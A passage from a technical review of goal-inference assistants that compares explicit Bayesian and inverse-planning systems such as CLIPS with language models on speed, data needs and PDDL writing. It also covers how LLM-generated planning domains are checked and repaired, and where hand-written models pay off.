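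How long a person has to wait depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel, as well as on the number of tokens. A reasoning model writes its tokens one after another. Steering a large model takes three language-model scores for each likelihood, or 216 for two hypotheses and 36 actions, but a computer can calculate many of these at the same time. An assistant that is already following the person needs to score only the latest action.

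Speed matters most for an assistant that has to respond at every step. SIPS took 0.7 seconds for each additional step when the possible goals were three gems, and 6.6 seconds when they were twenty server attacks. The reasoning models considered for AutoToM's household helper took more than a minute per step. AssistanceZero needs a graphics card, but with a reduced search it keeps up with the game on an old GeForce 1080 Ti. These tasks differ, and newer reasoning models may be faster, but explicit methods have an advantage because they carry their beliefs forward instead of starting again at each step.

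The advantage reverses when a system enumerates a long list. With ten items on the table, each new action requires 1,023 likelihoods, one for each combination of items. A reasoning model can dismiss most combinations in a sentence, but it may dismiss the right one. A hybrid system that keeps only twenty proposed goals can also exclude the right one, so this is the version to compare with a reasoning model on both computation and accuracy. No published study appears to have compared them on both measures using the same problems.

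### Whether larger models make explicit inference unnecessary

If the bitter lesson holds, the advantage of explicit inference will shrink as language models improve. The text-only results on MMToM-QA seem at first to fit this prediction. BIP-ALM, using a 6-billion-parameter model, led GPT-4 by 24 points (71.7% to 48.0%). The steered 405-billion-parameter model led DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, by 16 points (77.8% to 61.5%).

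But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both systems approach the maximum, even if one remains much more reliable. BIP-ALM made 28.3 errors per hundred questions and GPT-4 made 52.0, a ratio of 0.54. In the later comparison, the figures were 22.2 and 38.5, a ratio of 0.58. The explicit system made a little over half as many errors both times, so its relative advantage hardly changed.

Two comparisons are too few to show a trend, and both favour the explicit systems, which were trained on the simulator. All of the models are now old, and their scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Zhang and colleagues report 61.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini, while AutoToM's developers found o3-mini 15 points ahead on the same benchmark.

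A better test would compare free reasoning with explicit inference at several sizes of one family of models, with the same training examples and number of tokens for both. The researchers would then look at the ratio of errors at each size:

- If the ratio falls as the models get larger, the advantage of explicit inference is growing.
- If it stays the same, the advantage holds, even if the gap in percentage points shrinks.
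- If it rises to 1, the advantage has vanished.

Researchers should repeat the test with 4, 20 and 1,023 possible goals, and with tasks of ten to several hundred actions, because the results may differ with scale. Large models might match explicit inference with four possible gems but fail to keep track of a thousand combinations. They might also do better than explicit inference on long tasks, if small errors in the likelihoods add up faster than errors in free reasoning.

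## How much data and hand-written modelling the systems need

Hybrid systems are said to need little data, both to work out what a particular person wants and to be built in the first place. CLIPS needs little for either. It infers a person's goal from a few moves and an instruction, and nobody trains it on recordings of people solving the puzzle. But someone has to write down how the puzzle works, what people might want from it and how they talk about it.

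### Evidence about one person

The amount of evidence needed depends on how many goals are possible and how well each action tells them apart. Suppose n goals start out equally likely, and every action is three times as probable under the true goal as under any other. After k actions, Bayes' rule gives:

P(true goal) = 3ᵏ / (3ᵏ + n − 1)

With four goals, three actions raise this to 0.90. It takes five actions to pass 0.90 with twelve goals, and nine with 1,023 goals, which are the combinations of ten items on a table. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals, but the evidence needed grows much more slowly.

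Nine is an optimistic figure, because a real action is rarely evidence against every other goal. Someone who fetches plates shows that they want plates, but not whether they also want wine, so a helper may have to watch longer or ask.

In the flight experiment, every assistant saw five choices by each user. The exact Bayesian program learned much faster than the untrained language models, but a network trained on the program's guesses nearly matched it. Learning quickly about one person therefore depends on updating beliefs well, which a network can learn to do without explicit inference.

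### Data for building the system

A system that learned only from recordings would have to estimate how probable each action is under each goal in each situation. Estimating a probability of 0.88 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.05² ≈ 42 observations. Twelve goals and fifty situations would require 25,200 observations, many of which would be useless once someone moved the furniture. A neural network would need fewer, because it can generalise between similar situations. A planner calculates these probabilities from a map, without any recordings.

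Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from their behaviour. Researchers usually apply this method to a collection of expert demonstrations, but CLIPS applies it to a single episode while the person is still acting.

Some systems with explicit inference or planning, such as BIP-ALM and AssistanceZero, do need training data. In both cases the data came from a simulator with hand-written rules. The network in the flight experiment also learned from a hand-written Bayesian model. So a system that learns from a lot of data may still depend on hand-written modelling at an earlier stage.

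It is hard to say whether CLIPS needs less data than a pretrained language model. CLIPS used 18 worked examples and GPT-4V used none, but both also relied on pretraining. Eighteen examples of how people ask for keys were enough for the small language model inside CLIPS because it had already been trained on a huge amount of text.

CLIPS also received information in other forms. A modeller can write a short PDDL rule specifying that a key disappears after it opens a door, which a network might need many recordings to learn. GPT-4V was given the rules too, in words. The researchers also fitted CLIPS to behaviour by hand when they chose a different prior over β, the reliability parameter, for the household tasks "to match the less optimal actions taken in that domain".

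The CLIPS and NIPE experiments show that a hybrid system can work with little data, but not that it needs less than a language model. A fair comparison would give both systems the same examples, rules and hints about how people behave, which these experiments didn't do.

### What people had to write for CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prepared these parts for their two test settings:

| Part | Doors, Keys & Gems | Household tasks |
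|---|---|---|
| World in PDDL | Walls, doors, keys and gems | Household items and their places |
| Possible goals | 4 | 6 or 12, depending on the chore |
| Action costs | 4 versions | 1 version, in which every action costs 1 |
| Salient actions | Picking up, handing over, unlocking | Grabbing |
| Longest command | 3 actions | 4 actions |
| Commands left out | Several kinds, such as those with more than two types of action | Any that mention the speaker's own actions |
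| Example pairs of command and sentence | 18 | 12 |
| Prior over β | Gamma(0.5, 1) | Gamma(1, 2) |
| Estimate of the remaining cost | Search guided by the keys and doors still needed | Formula that counts the items and movements still needed |

(Gamma distributions are a family of curves over positive numbers, and the two values in brackets set the shape and spread.)

Some of these choices suit the test problems more than they suit real people. The household version leaves out commands that mention the speaker's own actions, as in "I'll get the plates, you get the forks", because none of its test instructions did so. The puzzle version can handle such sentences.

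The amount of modelling that has to be redone depends on how different the new setting is. A new puzzle map needs only a new PDDL problem file. A new chore in the same home needs new goals and perhaps new types of item. A workshop or a hospital ward would need a new version of almost everything in the table. The rules for updating beliefs and choosing help would stay the same, as would the general software libraries that CLIPS uses. The code that Tan, Ying and colleagues published has a separate folder for each setting, containing its PDDL files, speech model and planner configuration.

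The researchers also had to adapt the planner by hand for the household tasks. They first tried the search method from the puzzle, but it was unpredictably slow when they allowed a long search, and its cost estimates were unstable when they allowed only a short one. They replaced it with a formula derived by hand, which was faster and more consistent, and they hope to find an estimate that works across domains.

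Other hand-written parts look easier to automate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could identify salient actions by learning them from a collection of text or by finding the actions most distinctive of a goal. A language model could probably also write a dozen example sentences. The rules and costs of actions matter more, because a mistake in them changes the likelihood the system assigns to everything the person does.

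### How well language models write PDDL

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4 was asked to write PDDL rules for 41 actions from three domains: a household robot, parcel deliveries and changing a tyre. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Only three were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4 did not account for other things being stacked on top of an object the robot has to pick up.

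The household domain's 22 actions contained 53 of the errors, while the 19 actions in the other two domains contained only six. Those two domains were established benchmarks, so GPT-4 may have seen versions of them in training. The household robot also had a wider range of skills and stricter physical constraints. Designers starting on a new setting should probably expect an error rate closer to the household one.

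The errors were easy to correct once someone had found them. Experts described the factual errors in ordinary English, for instance that nobody can pick up an item after mashing it, and GPT-4 fixed all 56 after 59 messages. With the corrected rules, a conventional planner solved 95% of the household tasks, while GPT-4 planning on its own solved 15%.

Since then, language models have become much better at writing problem files, which describe the objects, starting state and goal, when somebody else supplies the rules. In the *Planetarium* tests of 2024, only about a quarter of GPT-4o's files described the right problem. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on a sample from the same benchmark. They also used six domains with numerical quantities or durations, such as fuel or the time an action takes. The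 models received the rules and one worked example, and could revise each file twice after automatic checks. These are the results in percent, from about 60 problems in each group:

| Language model | Familiar domains: right problem | Numbers and durations: passed every check | Numbers and durations: matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 73 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 97 | 13 |
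| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 22 |

The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports 24.8% to 34.2% accuracy on *Planetarium*, but these figures are out of date for the leading models.

A file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly, so the figures in the last column aren't accuracy scores. Some differences would matter for goal inference, though. Files often left out starting values or gave the planner the wrong quantity to minimise, and an inverse planner gets its costs from these parts. If the file sets the planner to minimise the number of actions when the person is trying to save time, a sensible shortcut will look careless. Most of the test descriptions were also fairly formal, so Rosa and colleagues name informal and incomplete requests as a next step.

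Writing the domain file, which holds the rules, remains harder. *Text2World* (2025) tested language models on hundreds of domains and found that reasoning models did best, but even the best had limited ability. *Agent2World* (2025) found on 103 of these domains that feedback from automatic validators improved the files' syntax more than their meaning.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as still far from producing domains good enough to deploy. The paper's method gives a language model feedback and searches through revisions of the domain. With GPT-5 mini, it produced a correct version of every test domain at least once, but a designer would need to know which attempt was correct. The feedback also came from problems and plans that the researchers knew to be right, and somebody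 would have to provide those in a new setting.

### Why checking a model stays costly

Suppose a language model writes the rules for a kitchen and leaves out the rule that people must open the drawer before taking the forks. Every plan that works in a real kitchen also works under these rules, because opening the drawer first is still allowed. But the planner will also find shorter plans that skip opening the drawer, and these fail in a real kitchen.

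Oswald and colleagues catch this kind of error by testing plans in both directions:

score = ½ × (share of the correct domain's plans that work in the new domain + share of the new domain's plans that work in the correct domain)

If all ten plans from the correct domain work in the new one, but only two of ten plans from the new domain work in the correct one, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6. Testing only the plans from the correct domain would reveal no fault. In an inverse planner, the missing rule would make opening the drawer look unnecessary, so a person who opened it to get forks would seem to want something else.

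The test in both directions needs a correct domain for comparison, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a new domain has nothing independent to check a specification against.

A second language model can act as a critic, but it may not be reliable. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand and judged 17 of them faithful to the description. Their critic had accepted nine of the 17 faithful files and three of the seven unfaithful ones. So 75% of the accepted files were faithful, compared with 71% of all the files, which makes the critic's approval very weak evidence that a file is faithful. The sample is small, though, and a stronger model might do better than GPT-4.1 mini, the critic in the main experiments.

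Bad criticism can also introduce errors into correct files. In three familiar domains, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after repair. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that a repair that fixes most of the errors and closely resembles the right one is still incorrect if it fails any test. The study left out one domain with deliberately misleading names because it was testing whether language models can use meaningful names as clues, but a reliable repair tool would also have to handle badly chosen names.

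People can check the rules without reading PDDL if a language model translates them into English. Guan and colleagues argue that this is no harder than checking plans, because anyone who checks a plan already has to keep the rules in mind. Correcting a rule also improves every later plan. These are good reasons to check the rules early, but the people who found the errors in their study were PDDL experts. Someone without that training can notice a false sentence about the kitchen, but the translation won't show them that a rule is missing.

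Using a language model to write a domain reduces the total work only up to a point, because an expert still has to check it. If an expert spends ten hours writing a domain and five hours checking it, a model that writes it instantly saves two thirds of the work, and saving more would require faster checking.

### Connecting the language model to the planner

Developers also have to connect the language model to the symbolic algorithm, usually by running the two in turn and passing results back and forth. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (Bembenek, 2025) criticises this approach in tools such as theorem provers and program verifiers, and the criticism also applies to many hybrid systems. The language model may interpret a symbol differently from the algorithm. When a checker rejects an answer, the next answer is not guaranteed to reflect the feedback,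 so the process may never reach a solution.

Rosa and colleagues tested models on domains with numbers and durations, without giving them a worked example. GPT-4.1 mini used up all three attempts on 42% of the problems, and on another 8% the process stopped because the model returned the same file again. With GPT-5.5, a better model, failure was rare but still occurred on about 2% of the problems.

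Bembenek proposes a design called a Neurosymbolic Transition System. The developer writes an ordinary symbolic algorithm that determines which steps are allowed. The system also keeps a running record for the language model, such as a text description of what has happened so far. Where several steps are allowed, the language model suggests which to try first. For example, a planner looking for forks might use the suggestion to choose whether to search the drawer or the cupboard first. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce an illegal step, and if the original algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, so does the combined system.

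This proposal has had very little testing. In the only experiment, which was small, ChatGPT produced successful derivations for a problem about types in a programming language. CLIPS already has one of the advantages Bembenek wants, because its language model only scores commands that the program has listed and can't add an invalid one. But no such design can detect a false rule about the kitchen, because the guarantees hold only for the rules that somebody wrote.

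*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists fragile interfaces and errors that spread from one step to the next among the limits on the reliability of language models that use symbolic tools. It predicts that these problems will matter more as systems use more tools.

### Where the work is worth the cost

Since language models write problem files much better than domain files, a sensible compromise is for people to write the rules and a language model to fill in the rest. *PlanCollabNL* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues) takes this approach for a person and a robot who share household chores. If the person says, "Let's tidy up the kitchen. By the way, I have back pain today," GPT-3 lists specific subgoals, such as storing a spoon in a drawer. A program removes any that mention an object, place or task missing from the PDDL domain, and GPT-3 checks whether the others make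 sense. GPT-3 also judges which subgoals suit each partner. The program turns these judgments into action costs, so the planner will tend to give the robot the heavy casserole.

On 114 requests, 94% of the subgoals in the final lists were correct, but the lists included only 84% of the subgoals they should have. The last check made the lists more accurate but less complete. GPT-3 was right more than 96% of the time when a person's or robot's condition gave no reason to favour or avoid anything, but only 71% to 77% of the time when it had to name particular subgoals. A newer model would probably do better. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues had not yet tried the system on a real robot.

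*PlanCollabNL* takes a goal that the person states, so it doesn't infer goals from behaviour. But an inverse planner could use the same kind of costs. If someone with back pain walks past the casserole, an observer learns little about whether they want it put away, and a model with a higher cost for lifting would account for this.

The nearest example of commercial use comes from Balyo and colleagues at Filuta AI, a company that uses planning to test video games. An expert writes a game's rules once and revises them only after a major change, and the same rules can serve for hundreds of tests. Software can read the starting state directly from the game, so only the goal of each test needs to be translated. Employees wrote the 90 goals in the experiment, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the rules. This makes the experiment more realistic than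 most, but it is still a benchmark and doesn't show how the tool performs in daily use. The testers also state their goals, so the system doesn't have to infer them. CLIPS, AutoToM and AssistanceZero do infer goals, but their published tests took place in simulators, stories and games.

Game testing suits a hand-written model because the rules are stable and the company uses them many times. Suppose a model takes 40 hours to write and check. That is less than five minutes per task over 500 tasks, but eight hours per task over five. If the model also reduces the rate of serious mistakes from 5% to 2%, it prevents 15 mistakes over 500 tasks, which is about 2.7 hours of work per mistake prevented. The model is worth writing if preventing a typical mistake is worth more than that.

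A warehouse that might send a shipment to the wrong port could easily meet this condition. A home kitchen probably wouldn't, because people keep moving things and a mistake such as fetching an unwanted fork is easy to undo. Hand-written structure may also add little where a language model can choose the structure itself, as in the earlier version of AutoToM.
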